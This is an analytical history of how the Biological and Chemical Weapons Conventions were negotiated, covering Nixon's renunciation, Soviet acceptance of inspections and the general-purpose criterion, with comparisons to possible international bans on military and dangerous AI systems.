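Diplomats had long treated chemical and biological weapons as one problem. In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for general disarmament that included eliminating all stockpiles of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as Tuzmukhamedov recounts. General disarmament made no progress. In 1966 the UN General Assembly separated chemical and biological weapons from general disarmament, but still treated them as a single issue.

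In August 1967, a diplomat at the UK Mission to the United Nations (1967) still had doubts about a treaty on germ weapons. Writing to a professor who had proposed one, the diplomat agreed that disarmament ought to be easier in this field, but feared that the Soviet Union could not possibly accept the inspections required and imagined that the United States would not accept a treaty without them.

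In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, although it held that verification was not technically possible at the time. On 1 July Fred Mulley, the minister responsible for disarmament, told Parliament that chemical and biological weapons should be a priority for the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva (Hansard, 1968). On 6 August he presented the proposal to the committee in a working paper on "microbiological warfare", which CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* lists among the British documents.

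Under Article VII of the BWC, parties help a member that the UN Security Council finds to be in danger because of a violation. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) traces the article to the British proposal.

Mulley followed with a draft convention on 10 July 1969 and, according to Hansard, an accompanying draft Security Council resolution. The government said the convention would ban "not only the use, but also the production and possession" of biological agents for warfare (Hansard, *chemical and biological warfare*). Britain wanted to ban biological weapons first and promise further talks on gas, which it considered more complicated.

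### Vietnam, dead sheep and the American review

By then the American programme was facing criticism at home. In March 1968 nerve agent had drifted from an army test site in Utah and killed thousands of sheep, and in February 1969 NBC broadcast a documentary on chemical and biological weapons. In an editorial that year, quoted in CBW Events, one newspaper asked why the precautions in Utah had failed and why the government had never told Americans what to do in a nerve gas attack. It added that defoliating jungles and using incapacitating gases in Vietnam violated the spirit of the Geneva Protocol, if not the letter.

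Officials privately conceded part of the criticism over Vietnam. In October 1969 the president's National Security Council staff wrote that the military's use of tear gas had gone beyond the "humanitarian and riot control" purposes the government had stated publicly. Troops were using it with high explosives and other lethal weapons, which made it easier to kill the enemy with fewer American casualties.

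In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for an immediate review of the chemical and biological warfare programmes. He also told his staff to stop saying "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped together two separate programmes. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department list of declassified papers, includes both requests. It also includes a letter from Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warning that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if Washington did not settle its position.

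The council's staff set out four options for biological weapons. The United States could keep a full capability, keep only agents that incapacitate people, do only offensive and defensive research, or do only defensive research. Only the last would let it support the British draft. Every agency preferred that option except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, argued for keeping the weapons when the council met on 18 November, but did not press the point when no one else supported him.

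President Nixon announced his decision a week later. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States renounced all biological warfare, including in retaliation, and limited its programme to defensive research. It would endorse the principles of the British draft, and the defence secretary would recommend how to dispose of existing stocks. But Nixon kept a chemical arsenal for retaliation. He extended the existing promise not to use lethal chemical weapons first to cover incapacitating ones, but exempted tear gas and herbicides.

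The announcement left out toxins, which the army could keep only if they counted as chemicals rather than biological agents. The New York Times reported that agencies disagreed over how to classify them, and members of Congress complained about the omission. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxin weapons too.

### The Soviet Union changes course

The treaty still needed Soviet consent. Throughout 1970 the Soviet Union insisted on a single convention for chemical and biological weapons, and many non-aligned countries favoured the same approach. On 30 March 1971 it changed position and submitted the *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) on behalf of nine members of its bloc. The draft covered only biological weapons and toxins, and included a commitment to negotiate in good faith on chemical weapons. *Germ warfare pact nearer*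 (1971), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, described the change as the sudden end of two years of criticism of the British draft.

American officials thought the Soviet Union had changed its position partly because it expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol, which Nixon had promised to send to the Senate. The Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin, had hinted that his government might move once the United States ratified it. Guhin, in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that Moscow apparently expected ratification fairly soon. If ratification was part of the bargain, the Soviet Union had to wait until 1975 for it, because of a Senate dispute over tear gas and herbicides.

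The Americans agreed to negotiate from the Soviet text, which lacked the British draft's article banning the use of biological weapons in any circumstances. They gave way on this, the main difference between the two drafts, but resisted clauses implying that the Geneva Protocol banned tear gas and herbicides.

In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon that an article banning use was unnecessary, because a state that could not make or possess the weapons could not use them. The Americans would ask instead for words in the preamble about excluding use. The treaty had started as a ban on both use and possession, but the officials who dropped the use ban thought they were giving up very little. This is why Article I does not mention use, an omission Iran tried to correct in 1996. The title changed too. Britain had called its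 draft a convention for the prohibition of "Biological Methods of Warfare", whereas the Soviet title named development, production and stockpiling.

On 5 August 1971 the United States submitted one draft of the convention, and the Soviet Union and six allies submitted another. The two differed only in title, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). The General Assembly approved the treaty in December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, saying the convention was a step forward but might weaken the ban in the Geneva Protocol, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

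### Which explanations the documents support

Historians have explained Nixon's decision by the low military value of biological weapons, fear that they would spread to poorer countries, America's nuclear arsenal, lobbying by scientists and public pressure. The evidence for these explanations is uneven. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so historians have to rely mostly on papers written at the time.

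The evidence best supports the explanation that biological weapons had little military value. The council's staff wrote that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". A small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could confidently predict the effects or keep them within the target area. The weapons were poor for retaliation because a victim might need days to realise that an attack had happened, and a counterattack would take more time to make anyone ill. They also decayed, so maintaining the stock of wheat rust, a crop disease, meant producing 16 tons of replacement a year at a cost of $800,000.

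Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons supports this explanation. The same officials reviewed both programmes in the same months, under the same public criticism. But nerve agents act quickly and suit a battlefield, the Soviet Union was known to have them, and retaliating in kind would force Soviet troops to wear masks and protective clothing too. Nixon kept about 30,000 tons of chemical agents and gave up biological weapons, which his advisers thought least useful. If public anger had decided the matter, he would have started with nerve gas, which had killed the sheep, or with the tear gas and herbicides that critics of the Vietnam War attacked.

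Nuclear weapons were part of the reason for this judgement, because the staff thought germ weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They also argued against chemical weapons on the grounds that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a gas attack, but this argument did not prevail. The nuclear arsenal therefore made it easier for Washington to give up biological weapons, which the military hardly wanted, but was not enough to make it give up chemical weapons, which had defenders.

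Public pressure also mattered, and it probably explains why the review took place in 1969, since the programme had run for more than two decades without one. The staff listed political drawbacks for every option that kept an offensive programme, called them "unacceptable" for a full arsenal, and saw almost no military gain to offset them. At the meeting on 18 November, Nixon said that public relations were very important. His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, told him that public interest was great and that the value of being able to retaliate with germs was unclear.

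The scientists' contribution is harder to judge. Tucker (2002), in *A Farewell to Germs*, gives weight both to the television reports of early 1969 and to the scientists around the White House. The best known was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a friend of Kissinger. In 1966 he had helped organise a petition to President Johnson, signed by thousands of scientists, but Johnson did not change his policy. Three years later President Nixon's science advisers, Meselson among them, reported that biological weapons were unpredictable, slow to act and hard to store. The council's staff gave much the same reasons in October. Historians also think the advisers' report helped persuade Laird to withdraw a paper by the Joint Chiefs that favoured keeping the weapons. The scientists seem to have succeeded in 1969 because they told officials that the weapons were useless, and officials by then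 had a political reason to listen.

The documents give much less evidence that fear of germ weapons spreading was a motive. Jonathan Tucker finds this motive plausible in *Biological warfare*, his review of a book by Ed Regis in Issues in Science and Technology. He suggests that American planners worried about hostile countries acquiring a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon's renunciation was meant to persuade those countries that such weapons were not worth the effort. That message would have been misleading, because secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale.

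The council's staff wrote that the agents were cheap and that virtually any industrial nation could make them. But their summary mentions poorer countries only as places where the United States might use incapacitating agents or tear gas, not as future owners of germ weapons. The summary condensed a longer paper, so the omission isn't conclusive. By 1971 Kissinger was telling Nixon that it was in America's interest to bind other countries to a policy it had already adopted. That fits Tucker's suggestion, but it fits any other reason for wanting fewer germ weapons equally well.

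All of this concerns the United States. The Soviet Union had a secret programme, so it is unlikely to have agreed because it thought the weapons were worthless. Most other governments had little to give up. The council's staff knew of no country that considered biological warfare an important part of its national security.

### Why the parties accepted a treaty without inspections

The BWC's lack of inspectors was unusual for the period. The NPT relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency for inspections, and the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America set up its own agency. The two superpowers could check limits on each other's missiles by satellite and radar, without entering the other's territory. The BWC only requires its parties to consult one another and allows them to complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself.

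Kissinger told Nixon in 1971 that inspections could not work without being extraordinarily intrusive, for the United States as well as the Soviet Union, so complaint procedures were the only system the parties could get. He said all the agencies considered such a system adequate because biological weapons were of "questionable utility".

The last step depends on the low value of the weapons, because even when stronger checks are unattainable, weak ones are adequate only if a cheat would gain little. American officials believed that a cheat would gain little. They had already given up their own biological weapons, so a Soviet violation would leave them no worse off than having no treaty, and they had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Any country that did comply was a gain. The British diplomat of 1967 had been right about Soviet resistance to inspections but wrong about the Americans, whose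 own disarmament had since made inspections seem less necessary.

The calculation also had a weakness that the council's staff had noticed in 1969. They accepted that a secret germ attack could kill a large part of the American population and that the government would probably not detect the attack or the attacker. They concluded that little could be done beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices. Inspectors might have helped where a biological arsenal would not have. Officials wrongly reasoned that because the weapons were useless to the United States, they did not need to worry much about others having them.

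### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Nixon's papers support Scharre and Lamberth's judgement that military value matters most. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and other scientists want autonomous weapons banned under a treaty modelled on the BWC and the CWC. Like biological weapons, autonomous weapons could become cheap and spread widely. But armies want them, which is a major reason the talks in Geneva have gone so slowly.

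AI models that find software flaws fail the same test. Nuclear weapons don't make these models redundant either, because a spy agency can use the models every day in peacetime and nobody can use a warhead that way.

An AI model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen most resembles the biological weapons Nixon renounced in 1969, because it would add little to the power of a state with its own laboratories. The main reason to ban such a model would be to prevent the spread of a cheap weapon, since anyone can copy a model's weights at almost no cost. The evidence that Nixon acted for the same reason is thin.

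The United States was able to close its germ weapons programme and carry on with microbiology, but AI developers may find it much harder to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping what a vaccine researcher needs. If they cannot, a ban would require governments to give up a valuable research tool as well as weapons knowledge they have no use for.

Superintelligence might also qualify, because one that nobody could control would be worthless to its owner. The council's staff saw the uncontrollable effects of biological weapons as a drawback, and people who want to ban superintelligence say much the same about it. But American officials based their judgement on field trials and a quarter of a century of experience, and governments have no comparable experience of superintelligence.

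Some of the political conditions of 1969 exist today for AI. Far more people signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence than signed the scientists' petition of 1966. But the germ weapons programme had few defenders beyond the Joint Chiefs, and no large industry depended on selling its products. Armies and some of the world's richest companies support AI.

No leading AI power has renounced a class of AI systems as Nixon renounced germ weapons. Browne and Miotti want Britain or the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then seek a treaty, the order that events followed from 1969 to 1972. The precedent supports their plan less than it seems to, because the United States lost almost no military strength by renouncing germ weapons. A government that stopped work on its most capable AI would give up something it wanted and would worry about rivals that continued.

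For the same reason, states could not safely follow the BWC in leaving inspections out of a treaty on superintelligence or cyberattack models, where a single cheater might gain a decisive advantage. They might accept weak checks in an agreement on models that help amateurs make pathogens, since a government that secretly kept one would gain little over its rivals. But the greater danger would then be a leak to a private group, and a complaint to the Security Council would come too late to prevent that.

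## Why the same ban on chemical weapons took until 1993

The parties to the BWC promised in Article IX to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. The talks took another 21 years. The American and Soviet armies held tens of thousands of tons of gas, and any country with a modern chemical industry could make more. Governments that had accepted a treaty on germ weapons without inspectors would not accept one on gas without them. Until 1987, the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors on terms that Western governments thought adequate.

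### Why gas needed inspectors

*The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute, sets out the official Western reasoning. Armies had repeatedly used gas and valued it more than germs, so a state that secretly kept some could gain a real advantage. Bernauer is somewhat sceptical, because many observers thought the armed forces simply did not want to lose a useful weapon. The two motives are hard to separate, because the usefulness that made armed forces reluctant to give up gas also gave states a reason to cheat on a ban.

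Cheating would also have been hard to detect from outside. A satellite can count missile silos, but a factory making nerve agent looks much like one making pesticide, so Western governments wanted inspectors on the ground. The Soviet bloc's draft treaty of 1972 followed the BWC in relying on consultations and complaints to the Security Council, and most Western countries rejected it. Japan suggested in 1974 that states first ban the chemicals they knew how to monitor and add others as methods improved. In private talks that began in 1976, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the ban should be comprehensive and that one state could ask to inspect another, but the Soviet Union insisted that the other state be allowed to refuse. The talks lapsed in 1980 as relations deteriorated.

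Without inspections, states with chemical weapons wanted to keep the means to retaliate. The United States had made no chemical weapons since 1969, but its army wanted binary munitions, in which two less toxic chemicals mix on the way to the target and form a nerve agent. Supporters argued that parts of the old stock had deteriorated and that NATO might have to use nuclear weapons sooner if it could not retaliate with chemical weapons. They also hoped that new weapons would push the Soviet Union to accept inspections. Congress refused to fund the weapons for a decade, then approved the money in 1985 on condition that the army destroy its older weapons. Final assembly began in December 1987. Seven European members of NATO, including Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway, said they would not station chemical weapons on their soil even in a crisis.

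France went further in 1987 and proposed letting every party hold a "security stockpile" of 1,000 to 2,000 tons during the ten years that destruction would take. It reasonably worried that if everyone destroyed gas at the same rate, a country with a small arsenal would soon have none while its larger neighbours still had plenty. But the proposal would have allowed states that had never owned gas to acquire it under a treaty meant to abolish it. Almost every other delegation objected, and President Mitterrand withdrew the proposal in September 1988.

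### The Soviet Union accepts inspection

The Soviet position began to shift in 1982, when Moscow agreed to let inspectors watch the destruction of stockpiles, but it still refused to let them look for hidden weapons or illegal production. In April 1984 the United States proposed a draft under which a party could demand an inspection at 48 hours' notice and the other side could not refuse. The Federation of American Scientists records that the Soviet Union immediately dismissed the draft, although it became the basis for the text that diplomats negotiated.

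The American draft favored the United States. Its mandatory inspections applied to government facilities, partly because the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of private property. The Soviet state owned its country's factories, so the whole Soviet chemical industry would have been open to inspection, while most American plants would not. In 1986 the United States extended the rule to private firms that supplied the government, but this did not fully satisfy the Soviet negotiators.

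According to Burck, in *Recent Progress Toward Chemical Disarmament*, some American officials championed inspections without a right of refusal, fully confident that the Soviet Union would reject them. In 1987 the Soviet Union admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons, announced that it had stopped making them, and agreed to reveal where it stored them once a treaty was in force. On 6 August that year its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory inspections on demand. Burck reports that the acceptance caused intense debate among American military and intelligence officials, who now faced the prospect of foreign inspectors at their own sites.

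In October 1987 the Soviet Union showed its chemical munitions to diplomats and journalists at the Shikhany military site. In December it said its stockpile was no more than 50,000 tons. NATO's estimates had usually been higher, at up to 300,000 tons and in some cases 700,000, but by the end of 1989 the United States had reportedly cut its estimate to about the Soviet figure. If that lower figure was right, Western governments had for years been arming against an arsenal several times larger than the real one, a mistake that inspections would have corrected.

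Bernauer attributes the Soviet change mainly to developments inside the socialist countries. A 1986 British proposal also helped by letting an inspected state offer alternatives to full access, such as samples taken around a building. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), who advised the British delegation on technical questions, still described the scope of these inspections as a particular difficulty in the negotiations in December 1990.

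### Iraq's use of gas

While the diplomats argued over inspections, Iraq was breaking the Geneva Protocol's ban on use, which both Iraq and Iran had joined. Iran reported the first Iraqi gas attacks in 1981, and from 1984 Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agent on a significant scale to stop Iranian offensives. Iraq usually denied using gas but sometimes said that Iran had used it first. Under Iraq's retaliation reservation, first use by Iran would have released Iraq from the Protocol. UN investigators found strong evidence against Iraq and no comparable evidence against Iran.

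The response was slow. A UN team confirmed in 1984 that somebody had used mustard gas and a nerve agent, probably tabun, but did not say who. In 1985 a Spanish doctor examined victims in European hospitals for the UN and confirmed new attacks, again without naming the attacker. By 1987 the evidence clearly pointed to Iraq, which was also gassing civilians, as at Sardasht in Iran. In March 1988 gas killed Kurdish civilians at Halabja, inside Iraq, and the Iraqi government refused to let a UN team investigate.

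The Security Council condemned the use of gas in resolutions of May and August 1988. In the second it promised to consider sanctions against any future use, but it imposed none for past use. Bernauer attributes part of this reluctance to a dispute that began around 1980, when the United States accused the Soviet Union and Vietnam of using toxins in South-East Asia (the "yellow rain" allegations). A UN inquiry was inconclusive. The Soviet bloc came to regard such investigations as Western propaganda and voted against a permanent procedure for them in 1982. The General Assembly did not agree on one by consensus until 1987.

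For several years, governments responded to Iraq's use of gas mainly by trying to restrict exports of the chemicals needed to make it. In 1985 Western and neutral countries began coordinating their export controls through what became the Australia Group, and the Soviet Union adopted its own controls in January 1986. Other governments considered arming themselves. Iranian officials hinted that they might make chemical weapons, though Iran later renounced the idea, and France was interested in a modern arsenal partly because it feared that more countries would acquire gas. By the end of the decade, official and press reports named between 10 and 20 countries, besides the two superpowers, as having chemical weapons. Most of these claims came from intelligence services, and nobody had verified them.

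In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris to restore the Protocol's authority. President Reagan had proposed the meeting and France hosted it. The participants condemned the use of gas and called for an early treaty banning the weapons altogether. They did not name Iraq, because they had agreed beforehand that the conference would not be a tribunal. Some Arab governments said they could not give up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France kept any link between the two kinds of weapons out of the final declaration.

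The conference brought 11 new members into the Protocol, and many governments used it to declare that they owned no chemical weapons. It had less effect on the treaty negotiations in Geneva. The negotiators there set up five working groups instead of three and tidied much of the text, but Bernauer found no significant progress in 1989 on any of the major political disputes.

### What industry contributed

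An inspected ban on chemical weapons, unlike one on germ weapons, required the help of a large civilian industry. Chemical companies feared that inspectors would take up their time and expose research their profits depended on. In October 1987 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made about 90 per cent of American chemicals, nevertheless announced its support for a treaty. It asked for protection of trade secrets, opposed widening the planned checks, and warned that no system of routine checks could be foolproof.

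The companies also helped find out what inspection would involve. From 1988, many governments tested the draft inspection procedures at working chemical plants and reported the results to the negotiators. In September 1989, industry representatives met officials from 66 states in Canberra and, for the first time, jointly promised to work for a global ban. The United States and Australia had first planned the meeting around export controls, but changed the theme because many developing countries saw such controls as a way to deny them technology.

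The chemical industry supported a treaty only once one looked likely, so its support does little to explain why the deadlock broke. It probably mattered more afterwards, when parliaments had to ratify a treaty that allowed foreign inspectors into private factories.

### The last two per cent

By late 1989 the Soviet Union was ready to give up all its chemical weapons, but the United States was not. On 25 September President Bush proposed that both countries cut their stocks by 80 per cent at once and by 98 per cent within eight years of a treaty taking effect. The United States would destroy the last 2 per cent only when every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. The next day the Soviet side offered to destroy its whole stock and never use chemical weapons, even in retaliation. The American offer was smaller than it sounded, because Congress had already ordered the army to destroy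 most of its older weapons.

The United States also wanted to go on making binary weapons, possibly even after the treaty came into force, but gave this up in 1990. In June of that year, the United States and the Soviet Union presented in Geneva an agreement to destroy chemical weapons (CBW Events, *USSR and negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention*). According to SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), their talks led them to exchange detailed information on stockpiles and commit to verified destruction, and led the United States to end its binary programme.

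The United States would still have kept the 2 per cent, a reserve of at least 500 tons, while other countries had to disarm completely. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers to Renounce Use of Chemical Arms* (1991) quotes an American official calling the plan "widely unpopular" with the other delegations.

When the United States and its allies fought Iraq in early 1991, they feared that Iraq would use gas against them, and American officials refused to say whether they would respond with gas. On 13 May, Bush (1991), in *Statement on Chemical Weapons*, pledged to give up the use of chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation", once the convention came into force. He also committed the United States to destroy its whole stock within ten years of that date, whether or not every other capable state had joined. This ended the American claim, dating from the 1920s, that a state attacked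 with gas could respond with gas.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, disagreed with this reading of the war. In *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, it urged Bush to reverse his decision, which it said would leave the United States exposed to attack. It also objected that a universal ban treated responsible countries and likely aggressors alike.

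Negotiators completed the text on 7 August 1992 (Fitzwater, 1992, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Chemical Weapons Convention*), and the Conference on Disarmament gave final agreement in September. The treaty opened for signature in Paris in January 1993, and 130 states signed within two days.

### The bargain in the final text

A state that joins the CWC gives up retaliation with gas and opens its territory to inspectors. In return it can have other members inspected, ask them for help if somebody threatens it with gas, and trade in chemicals on better terms than outsiders. The treaty allows no reservations to its articles, so a member cannot keep the right to retaliate as dozens of governments did under the Geneva Protocol.

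The timetable for destruction is strict. A state that joined at the start had 30 days to declare its weapons and 90 days to close the factories that made them. It had to begin destroying the factories within one year and the weapons within two, and to finish both within ten, with up to five more years in exceptional cases. The treaty forbids dumping the weapons at sea, burying them or burning them in open pits. For protection in the meantime, members rely on inspectors at every declared storage and destruction site, on masks and suits, and on help from other members. The treaty did not allow them a security stockpile or a 2 per cent reserve.

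Routine inspections cover civilian chemical plants as well. Companies report what they make and use, and inspectors visit some of the plants. The rules are strictest for the chemicals closest to weapons. If a member suspects another of cheating elsewhere, it can request a challenge inspection at short notice. The inspected state may not refuse or improperly restrict access. The word "improperly" leaves it some room to protect military and commercial secrets, but members may disagree about how much.

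The CWC's trade rules revive the idea of an export ban, which failed in 1925 partly because it favoured countries that already made gas. The CWC restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside the treaty. Any of those states can escape the restriction by joining, so Zanders describes it as an added incentive to join. Bush had asked for a stricter rule, under which members would refuse all trade in weapons-related materials with non-members.

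The trade part of the bargain stayed in dispute. Under Article XI, members may not keep trade restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty, and many developing countries expected the Australia Group to disappear. Most Western governments refused to abolish it until they were satisfied that the states under suspicion were complying. They argued that their Article I duty never to help anyone acquire chemical weapons came first.

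### The Cold War or Iraq

The dates suggest that the end of the Cold War mattered more than Iraq's violations. The main obstacle since 1972 had been Soviet resistance to inspection, which ended in August 1987, seven months before Halabja and well before the Paris conference. By then Iraq had been using gas on a large scale for three years, and governments had mostly responded with export controls and better investigations. If Moscow had still refused inspectors, the failure of the use ban would probably have led to more chemical arsenals, because each government that feared gas would have had another reason to own some.

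But Bush gave the Gulf War as his reason for the last American concession, which was to give up the reserve of chemical weapons. Better relations between the superpowers cannot explain that decision. The United States kept the reserve for twenty months after the Soviet Union offered, in September 1989, to destroy everything, and friendship with Moscow did not make it unnecessary because it was insurance against countries such as Iraq. SIPRI credits the threat of gas in the Gulf War with enabling the negotiators to finish.

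The war could also be seen as a reason to keep the reserve, and the Heritage Foundation saw it that way. Bush seems to have decided that the United States would gain more from a treaty that took gas away from other countries than from keeping 500 tons of its own, and he had learned from the unpopularity of the 2 per cent plan that he could not have both. The Soviet change therefore explains most of why a ban on possession became possible. Iraq helps to explain why the ban had no exception for retaliation and penalised states that stayed outside it. Without Iraq, there might well still have been a treaty in the 1990s, but perhaps a later one that let the United States keep a reserve.

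### What might make states give up AI they value

Chemical weapons are a better test than biological weapons of whether states will give up weapons they want. The United States gave them up even though its army had spent more than a decade asking for new ones.

It could do so partly because it had nuclear weapons and powerful conventional forces. Lena Trabucco, a researcher on military law writing for the Hoover Institution, observes that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Gas was useful to the superpowers but never central. The same might be true of an AI model built for one kind of attack, if its owner had other ways to deter or defeat an enemy, but it probably would not be true of general AI systems.

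The superpowers also gave up chemical weapons only once each could check the other's compliance. Wasil and colleagues expect that countries will likewise require verification before restricting AI, because of its strategic value. The superpowers accepted full inspection only when their rivalry was easing, but the United States and China might have to agree on a treaty while still competing hard. The chemical talks offer only a modest precedent for that. In 1982, when Cold War tensions were high, the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at sites where it would destroy weapons, but not a search for hidden ones.

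A government may give up a weapon because it fears what others might do with the same weapon, as Bush seems to have done. A government might likewise give up an AI model able to disable power grids if it worried more about hostile states and criminals having such models than it valued its own. But Bush made his decision after Iraq had used gas for years and then threatened American troops with it. The same fear had earlier led France to want its own chemical arsenal.

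Governments may also be held to conditions they never expected a rival to meet. American officials demanded inspections that no country could refuse, confident that the Soviets would reject the idea, and ended up having to open American sites. A government that now says it would restrict military AI if its rivals accepted inspectors could end up in the same position.

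## How the general-purpose criterion separates weapons from peaceful materials

In 1925 the League of Nations' chemists found no way to separate the materials of gas warfare from those of ordinary industry. The CWC nevertheless bans the possession of chemical weapons without closing chemical factories, and the BWC bans germ weapons without closing vaccine laboratories. Both rely on the general-purpose criterion, under which a substance's status depends on why its holder keeps it and whether its type and quantity fit that purpose. Anyone who wants to ban some AI systems but leave most lawful faces a similar drafting problem.

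### What the League's experts decided in 1932

The criterion grew out of the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932. In April the delegates agreed to choose whole classes of weapons to ban, looking for those most offensive, most effective against national defences or most threatening to civilians. A committee from 14 states then considered gas and germs. It agreed at once that gas threatened civilians, because an army can't control a gas cloud after releasing it, but it needed more thought to define a chemical weapon.

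In the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932), the committee's definition covered every substance that harms people or animals, from tear gas to snake venom. The committee rejected a list based on chemical composition because it wanted to include substances nobody had discovered yet. It also decided against grading substances by harmfulness, which would be slow and need constant revision. If the rules allowed milder gases, an army might also in good faith accuse its enemy of using a forbidden one.

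That definition covered much of what a chemical factory makes. The committee dealt with this by saying that chemicals are weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them". It also excluded harmless smoke screens, explosives that happen to give off poisonous fumes, and the disinfectants and medicines that armies need.

Zanders (2015), in *A Century of Chemical Weapons*, traces the foundations of the general-purpose criterion to this report, because it started from a ban on all toxic chemicals and treated lawful purposes as exceptions. That is fair for use in war, but the report didn't settle what a state could make or keep in peacetime. The Soviet delegation complained that the report mostly restated the Geneva Protocol, and asked for a ban on preparing for gas warfare instead.

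From November the committee, now with ten states represented, took up peacetime preparations. It concluded in the League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932) that governments could ban mustard gas and a few other substances, which had no known use except in war. But an industrial country could quickly make them from ordinary materials once a war began. Any list of banned substances would also go out of date as chemists discovered new poisons and found peaceful uses for old ones. The committee thought it impractical to ban chemicals with both peaceful and military uses.

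The remaining possibility was to allow the chemicals and forbid only the intention to use them in war. The committee doubted that anyone could prove such an intention. A government might support the production of arsenic compounds to fight tropical diseases, and a factory might keep unusually large stocks to meet sudden demand when fashions in dyes changed. The committee thought that government involvement would be telling only if a government ordered, for its own account, a substance believed to be useful only in chemical warfare. Others could then ask it to justify the order. In January 1933 the United Press Association reported that the experts had found the difficulties "practically insurmountable".

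### The British draft of 1933

Britain presented a complete draft disarmament treaty on 16 March 1933. According to Hansard (1933), the conference voted unanimously on 27 March to use it as the basis for further discussion. The British delegation had mistakenly included an outdated version of the chemical articles and replaced it in April with the text in the League of Nations' *Corrigendum to Document Conf. D.157* (1933).

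The corrected draft banned all preparations for chemical warfare, in peace as well as war, and divided materials into two groups:

- States could not make, trade or possess substances "exclusively suited" to chemical warfare, except in the quantities needed for protective experiments, medical research and laboratory work. They had to tell a Permanent Disarmament Commission how much they needed for the protective experiments.
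- States could make, trade and possess materials suited to both peaceful and military purposes, unless they did so "with intent to use them" in violation of the ban on chemical warfare.

Mustard gas was therefore unlawful unless a state had an accepted reason for holding it, while chlorine was lawful unless the state intended to use it as a weapon. The rule on chlorine depended on proving that intent, and the League's experts had said three months earlier that such proof was difficult.

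The draft also kept a right to retaliate with gas, on conditions that the parties would agree later. This right was hard to reconcile with the ban on preparations, since a state attacked with gas would presumably have had to improvise its reply. A government could also have argued that it was stockpiling chlorine only for lawful retaliation and therefore did not intend any violation. The general ban on preparations suggests that such a stockpile would still have been prohibited, and Zanders reads the League's solution as allowing defensive equipment but not chemical weapons kept for deterrence. The question never arose in practice, because the conference ended in 1934 without a treaty.

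The Trench describes the League's draft treaty as the first complete statement of the general-purpose criterion. Under the modern rule, a substance is forbidden unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. The draft contained all the parts of the criterion, but it applied this rule only to substances with no ordinary use.

### The wording of the BWC

Article I of the BWC applies a single test to all microbes, other biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", with no separate category for agents useful only in war. It therefore covers a synthetic toxin in the same way as one from a plant.

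The BWC prohibits agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. This rule applies to the stock itself, whereas the British draft relied on the holder's intent. A laboratory that keeps anthrax to develop a vaccine would have trouble justifying a tonne of it, or a collection of plague bacteria. An outsider with access to the laboratory could judge such a case without knowing its director's intentions.

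Article I covers prophylactic work, which means preventing disease, usually with vaccines, and protective work, which includes developing masks and detectors. It also covers "other peaceful" purposes, so the parties did not have to foresee every legitimate use of a microbe. They also did not specify how much of any agent a given purpose would justify.

For delivery equipment the BWC makes no allowance for small quantities, since a bomb built to spread disease has no peaceful use.

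### The wording of the CWC

Article II of the CWC defines chemical weapons as the following, "together or separately": toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them), munitions specifically designed to release them, and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions. Because of the words "together or separately", a state cannot escape the ban by storing its nerve agent and empty shells in separate depots.

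A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm "through its chemical action on life processes". This definition excludes high explosives, which kill by blast, but covers tear gas and anaesthetics, because temporary incapacitation is enough. It mentions humans and animals but not plants. The 1932 committee also left out plants, because it believed that any chemical able to damage them in war would also harm people or animals. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a herbicide could count as a chemical weapon if someone deliberately used it to harm people or animals.

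Read alone, this definition would outlaw bleach. The exception makes it workable. Toxic chemicals and precursors are not weapons where their holder intends them for purposes the treaty does not prohibit, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Article II lists four groups of permitted purposes:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful activities;
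- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as burning a toxic rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

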